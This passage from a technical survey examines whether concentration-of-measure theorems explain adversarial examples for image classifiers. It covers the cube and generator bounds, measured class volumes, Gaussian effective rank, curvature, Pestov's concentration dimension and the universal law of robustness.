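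The generator column depends on a different assumption, that the Lipschitz constant L equals 1. Fawzi and colleagues instead trained DCGAN, an image generator with 100 latent variables, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and estimated how strongly it stretches distances. From this they computed a perturbation guaranteed to be enough to change the classification of at least a quarter of the images. With ten equally likely classes and L = 1, the theorem puts this perturbation at 0.016 of the typical norm. With their estimates, it was 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.36 for SVHN, about 6 and 22 times as much.

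The number of latent variables was the same in both experiments, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.36 comes entirely from the generators' smoothness. If the generator for CIFAR-10 also stretched larger moves sixfold, the perturbation of 2L in the table would be longer than the image. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the smoothness is too cautious, which would make the true limits lower. Perturbations much smaller than these limits fooled their classifiers. Those that kept the image within the generator's range needed to be only about 0.03 of the typical norm for SVHN and 0.005 to 0.008 for CIFAR-10.

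Real photographs are not the output of a generator, so Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to datasets that a generator only approximates. The average perturbation needed to fool the classifier then rises by at most δ, the average distance generated images have to be moved for their distribution to match the real one. If the generator's pictures differ visibly from photographs, δ measured in pixel space may be larger than the theorem's original bound on the perturbation.

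### A surface has no volume in the cube

On the cube, if a class's images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space, the class has an infinite peak density $U_c$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any ε. This is true whether the surface's dimension d is 26 or 3,071.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed adding an independent random number between $-\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_1$ to every pixel value. The noisy images then fill a thin layer around the surface. This layer has positive volume, so the density is finite and the theorem applies to the noisy images. An attacker can first take a random step off the surface and then look for a perturbation of size $\epsilon_2$. They point out that attackers and defenders already do something similar, since some attacks begin with a small random step. They describe the argument as relevant at least in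 theory, but don't work out how large $\epsilon_2$ has to be.

For CIFAR-10 the sum is short. Let d be 26 and let the noise be at most 8/255. Around the surface there are 3,072 − 26 = 3,046 perpendicular directions, and in each of them the layer is 16/255, or about 0.063, thick. If the surface extends by about one unit in each of its own 26 directions, the volume of the layer is

$$0.063^{3046}\approx e^{-8433},$$

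which is about one part in 10^3,663 of the cube. The noisy images have a total probability of 1, so their peak density is at least $e^{8433}$. The guarantee therefore stays below zero as long as

$$e^{8433}\cdot\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon_2^2}}{2\pi\epsilon_2}\ \ge\ 1,$$

and it only becomes positive when $\epsilon_2$ reaches about 52.

No two points in this cube are more than $\sqrt{3072}=55.4$ apart, and two pictures made of independent random pixel values are typically only 22.6 apart. The thickened theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when $\epsilon_2$ is more than twice this typical distance. The bound then rises from 0 to 99% while $\epsilon_2$ grows by 0.014, but a perturbation this large lets the attacker replace the picture with nearly anything. With the misprinted exponent in the published theorem, the guarantee would start at 37, which is also too far to be useful.

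The rough assumption about the size of the surface has little effect on this result. If the surface stretched across the cube's whole diameter in each of its 26 directions, the start would move from 51.8 to 51.5. A surface can also have a large volume by folding back and forth, and Kiani and colleagues construct curves of limited curvature that pass through exponentially many of the cube's corner regions. Even if a curve visited all $2^{3072}$ of these regions, moving about one unit at each step, the start would still be about 45.

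The uncertainty about d doesn't help, because even with d = 500 the guarantee would start at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 48. For it to start at 1.74, the ℓ2 size of an 8/255 shift in every pixel value, the surface would need at least 3,068 of the 3,072 dimensions. Each direction perpendicular to the surface multiplies the density by 16, and at a perturbation size of 1.74 the factor $e^{-\pi\epsilon_2^2}$ can offset only about four such directions.

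Adding more noise makes the guarantee start at a shorter distance, but it also destroys more of the picture. With noise of 5/255, the layer is so thin that the guarantee would start at a distance of 56, which is farther than the cube extends. With noise of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, it starts at 26, but the noise alone moves the picture by about 8. The starting distance approaches zero only as the noise covers the whole brightness range, which leaves nothing of the picture to classify.

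### Copying pixels leaves the true limit unchanged

An infinite density removes the guarantee, but it doesn't make a dataset more robust. Shafahi and colleagues give a case where this can be proved, in which each MNIST pixel is replaced by a b × b block of identical pixels. The pixel count n rises from 784 to 3,136 with b = 2 (56 × 56 images) and to 12,544 with b = 4 (112 × 112 images). The enlarged images contain no new information, and their intrinsic dimension is unchanged.

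Suppose that for every classifier of ordinary MNIST, a random image of some class has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least p. Their theorem shows that for every classifier of the images enlarged to b times the side length, a random image of that class then has an adversarial example within bε with probability at least p. The converse also holds.

The proof builds a classifier for small images from any classifier for large ones by enlarging each small image and passing it to the large-image classifier. A perturbation of size ε in the small image becomes one of size bε in the large image, because each changed value now appears $b^2$ times. By assumption, perturbations of size ε fool the combined classifier with probability p. They can only do so by fooling the large-image classifier, so perturbations of size bε must fool that classifier with probability at least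 p.

For the converse, the combined classifier shrinks a large image by averaging each block, then applies a classifier for small images. Averaging reduces a perturbation of size bε to at most ε, so if the perturbation fools the combined classifier, its averaged version fools the small-image classifier.

The ℓ2 norm of an image also grows by a factor of b, so the perturbation remains the same fraction of the typical norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation wouldn't have to grow at all, since copying pixels leaves the largest pixel change the same and averaging them can't increase it.

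If the pixel count were the right dimension for the sphere formula, doubling b would halve the relative perturbation. The theorem rules this out when the added pixels are copies. It is consistent with using the intrinsic dimension, but equally consistent with using any other quantity that copying doesn't change, including the original pixel count of 784.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by saying that the peak density grows at exactly the rate needed to cancel the shrinking exponential, but this can't be literally true. In an enlarged picture the pixels of each block are identical, so the images lie in a 784-dimensional subspace of pixel space, which has zero volume. The density is therefore infinite for every b above 1, and the cube theorem gives no guarantee, although the best possible classifier is exactly as vulnerable as it was for b = 1.

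### The experiments on enlarged MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues also trained networks on the enlarged images. With ordinary training, the networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. By the theorem, this extra weakness must come from the way the networks learn and not from the data, since one could shrink each image by averaging and use the small network.

They then used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. The curves plotting the share of images that fooled the network against the size of the perturbation now followed the theorem. The curves doubled in width each time the image side doubled, from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 to 112 by 112. Each network also changed abruptly from robust to vulnerable at a critical perturbation size, and the cube bound has a similar abrupt transition.

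Shafahi and colleagues infer from these two features that the adversarially trained networks may operate close to the fundamental limit. The inference is weak because networks that fell short of the limit by the same factor at each size would produce curves with the same proportions. An abrupt change would also appear if most digits lay at a similar distance from the boundary that a particular network had learned.

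A further comparison used MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels, which has 3,136 dimensions, and CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, although the two have almost the same number of dimensions. This is good evidence that the pixel count doesn't determine robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to $U_c$, which they treat informally as a measure of how simple an image class is. They argue that neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, so CIFAR-10's classes spread out more, have a lower peak density and lie near more complex manifolds of higher dimension. But $U_c$ is infinite for the enlarged MNIST. If photographs lie on a surface, it is infinite for CIFAR-10 too and can't rank the two datasets.

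Intrinsic dimension ranks MNIST (13) and CIFAR-10 (26) in the right order, but the sphere formula then puts the required perturbations only a factor of 1.4 apart. That seems too little to explain why CIFAR-10 is, as Shafahi and colleagues describe it, vastly more susceptible. The datasets also differ in contrast, in variety within a class and in how accurately networks can classify them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of dimension.

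### Measuring the volume of image classes

Real photographs carry noise, so their classes may have a small positive volume instead of none. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure this volume and how it changes with resolution. They made their pictures by shrinking large images, so the higher-resolution versions contain more detail, unlike in the enlarged MNIST.

They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten commercial and open image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each picture. For this test they shrank the pictures to squares 32, 48, 64 and 96 pixels on a side, so n ranges from 3,072 to 27,648.

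For each class they computed the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the images vary, in order from the widest to the narrowest. They then placed a box around the images with its sides along these directions. Its volume is the product, over all n directions, of the distance between the two most extreme images. A box with sides along the pixel axes would be much larger, since it couldn't follow the correlations between pixels. They converted the volume into a decay rate,

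$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n},$$

so that the volume equals $e^{-\lambda n}$ and the average side of the box, in the geometric sense, is $e^{-\lambda}$. A class that filled the whole cube would have λ = 0. A class in which every pixel value stays below one half would have λ = 0.69.

The table gives the average decay rate of the classes. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows the smallest root-mean-square change per pixel value at which the cube theorem could give a guarantee, on a scale where a change of 1 turns black into white.

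| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | Change per pixel value at which a guarantee could start, at 32 × 32 and at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.50 and 0.96 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.51 and 0.85 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.64 and 0.93 |

The rate rises with n, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially. For VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels, the average rate corresponds to a volume of one part in 10^1,067 of the cube. A box around a whole dataset is small too, so the volume is small partly because all the pictures in a dataset resemble one another. But the classes take up less volume than their datasets, and the gap widens with resolution. For VegSeed, the rate for a class exceeds the rate for the whole dataset by 0.37 at 32 pixels and by 0.60 at 96.

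### Why the cube guarantee falls below zero

A class with total probability 1 inside a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$ has a peak density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$. If γ is the mean squared change per pixel value, the cube theorem then gives

$$1-\frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

Because n multiplies πγ − λ, the exponential is enormous and the expression is far below zero whenever πγ is smaller than λ. Successful attacks in the same paper typically used perturbations with γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Even at the upper end, πγ is about 0.0003, far below λ, which is at least 0.80.

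The theorem becomes less useful at higher resolution. For VegSeed, γ would have to exceed 0.25 at 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96. An attacker allowed a γ of 0.93 could turn almost every black pixel white.

Most of the images behind these rates are altered copies of the originals. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, and 300 points vary in at most 299 directions, so a box around them has zero volume in any space with more dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed more images than dimensions, so they made 100 altered copies of each photograph using flips, rotations, cropping, zooming, filtering and JPEG compression. They made 60 copies of each picture for Food-30 and 36 for ResynthDB, which gave every class at least 30,000 images. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

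Without the altered copies, at least 2,773 of the 3,072 sides of a VegSeed box would have zero length at 32 pixels, and at least 27,349 of 27,648 at 96 pixels. The volume therefore depends heavily on how strongly the software rotated, filtered and compressed the photographs. Different alterations would give different rates, and the rate would be infinite if the box were built from the original photographs alone.

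The number of images also affects the rise with resolution. When there are barely more images than dimensions, the narrowest principal components look much narrower than they are, because they are the directions in which this particular sample happens to vary least. For pure random noise with 30,000 independent samples, this error would raise the decay rate by about 0.03 at 32 pixels and by about 0.39 at 96. Altered copies of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the error in the real measurement is probably larger, and it may account for part of VegSeed's rise from 1.82 to 2.91 in the last step. In the pure-noise case, the error would add less than 0.1 to the earlier rise from 0.80 to 1.82, which is too little to explain it.

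Other errors go the opposite way. A box overestimates the volume of a class because the box's corners are mostly empty. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball fills about $e^{-3.3n}$ of the smallest box around it, so a class with a rounded shape would have a much higher decay rate than its box.

The conclusion about the cube theorem doesn't depend on precise rates. At 32 by 32 pixels and a γ of 10⁻⁴, the guarantee could rise above zero only if λ were below about 0.0007, which would mean the measured rate was more than a thousand times too high. The class would need to span nearly the full range of brightness in nearly all 3,072 directions, and its pictures would look like static. The box doesn't have to contain the whole class either. If only one image in a billion fell inside the VegSeed box, the peak density would still be at least 10^1,058.

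Since $U_c$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$, the expression above is the strongest guarantee the theorem could give. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example exists, which doesn't follow, because a class with a higher peak density would have an even weaker guarantee. They are still right to conclude that the theorem has no bearing on these classes. The measurement doesn't limit the attacker, though. In their own attacks, the perturbation needed to fool a network became smaller as the resolution rose, while the volume of the classes was shrinking.

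## Which notion of dimension does a concentration bound need?

The sphere formula depends on the manifold dimension d because a round sphere is equally wide in every direction. Images may vary in 40 directions but spread much farther along one than along the other 39. A Gaussian distribution is the simplest model with unequal widths, and its concentration function has an exact formula.

### The widest direction of a Gaussian

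Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix S. The eigenvalues of S, $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$, are the variances along n perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ is the standard deviation along the widest one. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove that every set A of probability α satisfies

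$$\mu(A_\epsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)$$

for ℓ2 perturbations. The matrix $S^{1/2}$ turns a standard normal vector into one with covariance S, and it stretches distances by a factor of at most $\sigma_{\max}$. Expanding a set by $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$ before this map therefore adds only points that land within ε of the set afterwards, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does the rest. Equality holds for a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the widest direction. The map is a simple generator in the sense of Fawzi and colleagues, with $\sigma_{\max}$ as its Lipschitz constant.

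Neither n nor d appears in the formula. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.01 in 3,071 others has the same concentration function as a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in all 3,072. Their data vectors differ in length, though, with a root-mean-square length of about 1.1 for the first and 55 for the second. A perturbation of size 2 is therefore longer than a typical vector from the first distribution but only 4% as long as a typical vector from the second.

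For a Gaussian centred on the origin, the mean squared length is the total variance. Let ρ be the size of the perturbation as a share of the root-mean-square length, and let r be the effective rank, the total variance divided by $\lambda_1$. Then $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}=\rho\sqrt r$, and the least expansion is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\rho\sqrt r\right).$$

Expanding by $\rho=2.33/\sqrt r$ is enough to take any set with half the probability to 99%. This has the same form as the sphere bound, $2.88/\sqrt d$, with r in place of d and a slightly smaller constant. If all the variances are equal, r is the number of directions. If the variance along the k-th direction falls as $1/k^2$, r is only 1.64, even though the Gaussian has nonzero variance in all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space.

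### A calculation for CIFAR-10

The participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, bounds the effective rank r. The sum of the squares is at most $\lambda_1$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is at least r. The sum of the squares is also at least $\lambda_1^2$, so the participation ratio is at most $r^2$. Salvatore and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about 10 for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, which puts r roughly between 3.2 and 10.

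CIFAR-10 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their total variance is about 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. The widest direction has at least a tenth of this variance, so $\sigma_{\max}$ is at least about 4.4. The table compares a Gaussian of this kind with one that has the same total variance spread equally over all 3,072 directions. The starting set is an error region with a probability of 5%.

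| | Participation ratio of 10 | Equal variance in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\max}$ | at least 4.4 | 0.25 |
| Least expansion for an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 | at most 6.3% | 64% |
| Least expansion for an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.74 | at most 10.6% | nearly 100% |
| Perturbation that expands every such region to 99% | at least 17.4 | 0.99 |

The limit of 10.6% also holds for the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows ℓ2 changes of at most 1.74. The 17.4 in the last row is close to 19.6, the typical distance between two random images from this distribution. The results depend little on the rough inputs. The 6.3% becomes 6.7% with a pixel standard deviation of 0.20, and 5.7% with the smallest effective rank that the participation ratio allows.

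Images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the 6.3% limit relies on a weaker assumption. It describes a half-space, so it depends only on how the images spread along the widest direction. The half-space expands more than the Gaussian formula predicts if the real data are unusually dense just beyond its boundary, and less if there is a gap there.

The covariance matrix also leaves out the shape of the data. For example, the closed curve in 100 dimensions with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t, all divided by $\sqrt{50}$, lies at distance 1 from the origin and has the same variance in every direction, so its effective rank is 100. For a Gaussian with this covariance, expanding any set with half the probability by 0.2 covers at least 97.7% of the probability. But the curve is about 184 units long, so expanding an arc containing half of it by 0.2 adds only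 about 0.2 at each end and covers 50.2% of the curve.

A high effective rank is therefore not enough for strong concentration, but it is necessary unless outliers produce most of the variance. Moving a point changes its position along the direction of greatest variance by at most the distance moved, so in a concentrated distribution most points must lie close to the median along that direction.

### Narrow clusters and distant clusters

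Images with a low intrinsic dimension can still concentrate at small perturbations. If the images lie on a flat disc of radius 0.1 at a distance of 10 from the origin, their intrinsic dimension is 2. The disc is only 0.2 wide, so expanding any nonempty set of images by 2% of the typical norm covers all of them. The sphere formula with dimension 2 would instead give a perturbation larger than the typical norm just to expand any set containing half the images to cover 99% of them.

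CIFAR-10 has this property mildly. Its average pixel value is about 0.47, so the typical norm is about 30, while the root-mean-square distance from the average image is about 14. When distances are measured relative to the typical norm, the effective rank of at most 10 acts like a dimension of at most 45.

High dimension doesn't guarantee concentration either. Pestov, in *Intrinsic dimension of a dataset*, describes two parallel copies of a high-dimensional unit sphere, a distance of 1 apart, each with half of the probability. Nearest-neighbour estimators would give a high dimension for this dataset, because the neighbours of a point all lie on its own sphere. But expanding one sphere by less than 1 adds no probability to the half it already has.

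Small error regions behave differently. A region with a probability of 1% must have at least half of that probability on one of the two spheres, so it covers at least 1% of that sphere's surface. If the sphere has thousands of dimensions, a small expansion of the region covers almost all of it. The adversarial risk therefore quickly reaches about 50% and stays there until ε is large enough to cross the gap. If all of a classifier's errors fall in one of two distant clusters, the gap can protect only the images in the other.

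### Curvature

A theorem of Lévy and Gromov gives a condition under which a d-dimensional surface concentrates at least as strongly as a sphere. The condition is on the Ricci curvature, which measures whether paths that start side by side along the surface draw together or move apart, averaged over the surrounding directions. On a d-dimensional sphere of radius R, the Ricci curvature is $(d-1)/R^2$ everywhere. If a closed surface has Ricci curvature at least this large at every point and in every direction, and the data are spread evenly over it, then every set expands at least as much as a cap of that sphere with the same share of the area.

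Dimension estimators don't measure this curvature. For example, a tube 10 units long whose cross-section is a 42-dimensional unit sphere has 43 dimensions, the same as the estimate for ImageNet, but its Ricci curvature is zero along its length. Expanding the half of the tube from one end to the middle by 1 unit, about a third of the typical norm, increases its coverage from 50% to 60% of the tube. Expanding a hemisphere by the same distance covers about 98% of a 43-dimensional sphere with the same typical norm. The effective rank is 1.1 for the tube and 44 for the sphere, so it does distinguish them.

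The Ricci curvature in the theorem depends only on distances along the manifold, not on how the manifold bends in pixel space. A sheet of paper rolled into a Swiss roll has zero Ricci curvature, because rolling it doesn't change those distances. A one-dimensional manifold, such as Lawrence's ring of rotated 6s, also has zero Ricci curvature.

Measuring the Ricci curvature of a real image manifold is infeasible. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) concludes that robust estimates of geometry make sense only when the intrinsic dimension is low. It estimates that if 50 points are enough to recover the geometry of a circle reliably, a two-dimensional surface needs about 2,500 and a three-dimensional sphere about 125,000. At that rate, MNIST, which has about 13 dimensions by the nearest-neighbour estimate, would need about 10²² images. The theorem requires even more, because its lower bound on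 the curvature must hold at every point.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covers Gaussians and positively curved surfaces with one theorem. It replaces the dimension with a constant $\sigma_k$, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of class k. For a Gaussian class $\sigma_k$ is $\sigma_{\max}$, and for a sphere of radius R it is about $R/\sqrt d$. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share e of the class. For an attacker who moves images along the manifold by more than

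$$\epsilon_0=\sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(1/e)},$$

the share of the class that stays correctly labelled is at most $e^{-(\epsilon-\epsilon_0)^2/2\sigma_k^2}$. With an error rate of 5%, $\epsilon_0$ is $2.4\,\sigma_k$. If $\sigma_k$ is 4.4, the smallest value that the CIFAR-10 calculation allows, the theorem guarantees nothing below a perturbation of 10.7.

Dohmatob also claims that changing each of the n features by about $\epsilon_0/\sqrt n$ is enough, which would bring the pixel count back into the bound. This can't be right in general. A counterexample is a class with a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier that errs only on the 5% of points whose first coordinate exceeds 1.64. The attacker has to raise the first coordinate, so the average ℓ∞ distance to an error is 1.67, but Dohmatob's formula gives at most 0.037. Prescott and colleagues prove an exact bound for this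 distribution under the ℓ∞ norm that doesn't depend on n.

### Dimension defined by concentration

Pestov avoids the problem of choosing a dimension by defining it through the concentration function itself. Let g(ε) be the largest share of the data that can remain uncovered after a set with at least half of the probability expands by ε. The concentration dimension is

$$\dim=\frac{1}{\left[2\int_0^1 g(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon\right]^2}.$$

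If the uncovered share drops quickly as ε grows, the integral is small and the dimension is high. For the two parallel spheres, g stays at one half until ε = 1, so the integral is one half and the dimension is 1, however many dimensions the spheres have. For a single unit sphere of high dimension d, a normal approximation gives a dimension of about 1.57d. For a Gaussian with total variance 1, extending the integral to infinity gives 1.57 times the effective rank.

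Pestov requires three properties of any intrinsic dimension. It should grow without limit exactly when a family of datasets becomes concentrated. It should be nearly the same for datasets that are close under a distance that compares the functions one can define on them. For a sphere, it should be proportional to the ordinary dimension. The correlation dimension and several other estimators fail the first two requirements. Oddly, the definition gives a single point infinite dimension, since any expansion of the point covers the whole dataset.

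The formula also depends on the unit of distance. If the integral runs to infinity, doubling every distance doubles the integral and divides the dimension by four. A ratio of two distances avoids this dependence. The observable diameter is the most that a function on the data can differ between two random points, ignoring rare cases, if the function changes no faster than the distance moved. *An axiomatic approach to intrinsic dimension of a dataset* (2007) compares it with the characteristic size, the median distance between two points. A small ratio of observable diameter to characteristic size indicates the curse of dimensionality. On a unit sphere, as the dimension $n$ grows, the characteristic size approaches 1.41 and the observable diameter shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

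The main drawback of Pestov's definition is that computing the dimension requires searching over all sets with at least half of the probability, which Pestov considers intractable in general. Finite samples cause another problem. Pestov shows that a set of any number of points, all at distance 1 from one another, has a concentration dimension of 1, because half of them can expand by almost 1 without reaching another point. A photograph collection also consists of separate points, so it looks unconcentrated at distances smaller than the gaps between them, whatever distribution the photographs came from.

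Even when the concentration dimension is known, it may not be useful. A low value means that some smooth function separates the data well, but that function may be too complicated to compute. Pestov suggests allowing only functions from a simple class. *Intrinsic Dimension of Geometric Data Sets* (2018) develops this idea by treating a dataset as points together with a chosen set of functions on them. It revises the axioms for dimension to fit this setting and constructs a dimension from observable diameters.

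Pestov also discusses a measure by Chávez and colleagues that is easier to compute. It divides the square of the mean distance between random points by twice the variance of that distance. For the two parallel spheres, this formula levels off at 49 as their dimension grows. Pestov reports 98, apparently because the calculation leaves out the factor of two. Both values are far above the concentration dimension of 1.

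### The universal law of robustness

Concentration also limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the network's Lipschitz constant L, so a small perturbation can change the output of a network with a small L only slightly. Their condition on the data, c-isoperimetry, is that every function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

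$$P\left(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\right)\ \le\ 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Here d is the dimension of the data space. Uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled Gaussians satisfy this condition with a constant c that doesn't depend on d.

Suppose that a network with p parameters fits N images with partly random labels, and that its training error is clearly below the level of the label noise. Then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

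$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}.$$

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about N × d parameters, but N parameters are usually enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

The argument is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. The average output of f is at least 1 away from one of the labels, so f must deviate from its average by at least 1 to fit that label. By isoperimetry, the probability of this is at most of order $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. About half of the N images have that label, so f fits them all with probability at most of order $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A network with p parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ clearly different functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least $Nd/L^2$. Solving for L gives the law.

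The law is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke point out that N random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a function can place a smooth bump of the right height on each one. Each bump needs d parameters for its position and one for its height, which makes N(d + 1) in total.

### Which d the law needs

The proof uses only the ratio d/c in the isoperimetry condition, not a dimension count. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, notes that d can be a free parameter of this condition, which makes sense in any space with distances and probabilities. For a Gaussian with a total variance of 1, d/c is the effective rank. If the effective rank is at most 10, the bound would require at most about 500,000 parameters for Gaussian data with as many samples as CIFAR-10 has images, compared with 154 million if d is the pixel count.

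Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for real images with a smaller effective dimension, and quote nearest-neighbour estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They prove the law in terms of intrinsic dimension for surfaces whose Ricci curvature is at least proportional to that dimension. They warn that scale matters, because a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r < 1$ behaves like a unit sphere of dimension $d/r^2$. If the variation within each group of MNIST digits were a third as wide as the law assumes, 13 dimensions would count as 117.

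The table multiplies the number of images by different dimensions. For ImageNet, it uses 14 million images, the figure in their paper, instead of the 1.28 million in the usual training set.

| Dataset | Dimension | Parameters (N × d) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 0.8 million |
| MNIST | 97 | 5.8 million |
| MNIST | 784 (pixels) | 47 million |
| ImageNet | 43 | 0.6 billion |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 28 billion |
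| ImageNet | 150,528 (pixels) | 2.1 trillion |

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With effective dimensions between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. They consider this prediction far from perfect but much better than one parameter per image.

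Bubeck and Sellke predict that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. But their prediction corresponds to an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000, while the estimate they quote is 40. An effective dimension of 40 would require about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of the networks that already existed.

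They call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, and nobody knows the right noise level for MNIST. Peter's version of the law also has explicit, unoptimized constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. With these constants, c = 1 and the full 784 pixels, it rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 on 60,000 images only for networks with fewer than about 50 parameters. The predictions in the table therefore assume that the true constants are close to 1.

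### Versions without isoperimetry

The law still holds for data in separate clusters, because Bubeck and Sellke allow the data to be a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, provided there are many more images than clusters. A smooth function is nearly constant within each cluster, so it can't match random labels there. Peter replaces the worst of the clusters' constants c with their weighted average. Peter also proves the law under a weaker kind of concentration, in which large deviations are exponentially rare, but less rare than under a Gaussian. That version covers only networks with at most about 61 parameters per image, and somewhat fewer once logarithmic factors are included.

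*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry condition and assumes only that the data lie in a ball of radius 1. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L becomes $\sqrt{N/p}$. No factor of d can hold for every bounded dataset, because the data may lie along a line segment, where a smooth function can vary a lot however many pixels the images have. Under this bound, a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough for a smooth fit.

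Wu and colleagues consider their result consistent with reports that about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per image, so it is equally consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law at an effective dimension of about 20. The parameter count is evidence only against using the number of pixels as the dimension, and only if the law's constants are close to 1.

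Their second bound, which holds for networks of any size, requires L to be at least of order $N^{1/d}$. Many images in a low-dimensional space lie close together, and a function must change quickly to give nearby images different labels. Low dimension therefore strengthens this bound, although it weakens the other law. Wu and colleagues use the ambient dimension, for which $N^{1/d}$ is 1.01 on MNIST. If the intrinsic dimension could replace it, the value for d = 13 would be 2.3. But the theorem divides this number by at least 768, so the bound is too weak to be useful in practice with either dimension.

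Other work has relaxed the law's conditions on the network and the training loss. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions of the law from squared error to a wider family of losses that includes common classification losses.

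## How concentrated are image datasets when concentration is measured directly?

Researchers can also estimate the concentration function $h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)$ from the images themselves, without choosing a dimension, by searching for the set of probability α that grows least when expanded by ε. Any set of this probability could in principle be a classifier's error region, so the least expansion determines the intrinsic robustness, $1-h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)$. This is the highest adversarial robustness that a classifier with an error rate of at least α can reach.

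No algorithm can check every set, so a search may miss the one that expands least, which makes the data look more concentrated than they are. Each set the search finds gives an upper bound on the concentration function and a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. For example, if a set with 5% of the probability expands to 18%, intrinsic robustness at an error rate of 5% is at least 82%.

Gilmer and colleagues had already tried such a search on MNIST. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that Gilmer's group found a set containing 1% of the probability, at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. A typical digit has a norm of about 9. If the digits were spread evenly over a sphere of that radius in 784 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues' theorem would limit the average distance to about 0.8, an eighth of what they found. But adversarial risk depends on how many images lie within a small distance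 ε of the set, which the average distance doesn't show.

### Searching among boxes and balls

The photographs in a sample usually lie much farther apart than ε, so an unrestricted search could draw a tiny ball around each of 5% of them and find that expanding the balls by ε takes in no others. But the same balls would contain almost no new photographs.

Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only among sets simple enough that the fraction of the sample they contain predicts the fraction of new images they contain. The expanded sets have to be simple too. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the error region is everything outside T boxes. If the boxes don't overlap, expanding the region by ε moves each box's walls inwards by ε. For ℓ2 perturbations, the error region is a union of T balls, and expanding it by ε adds ε to each radius.

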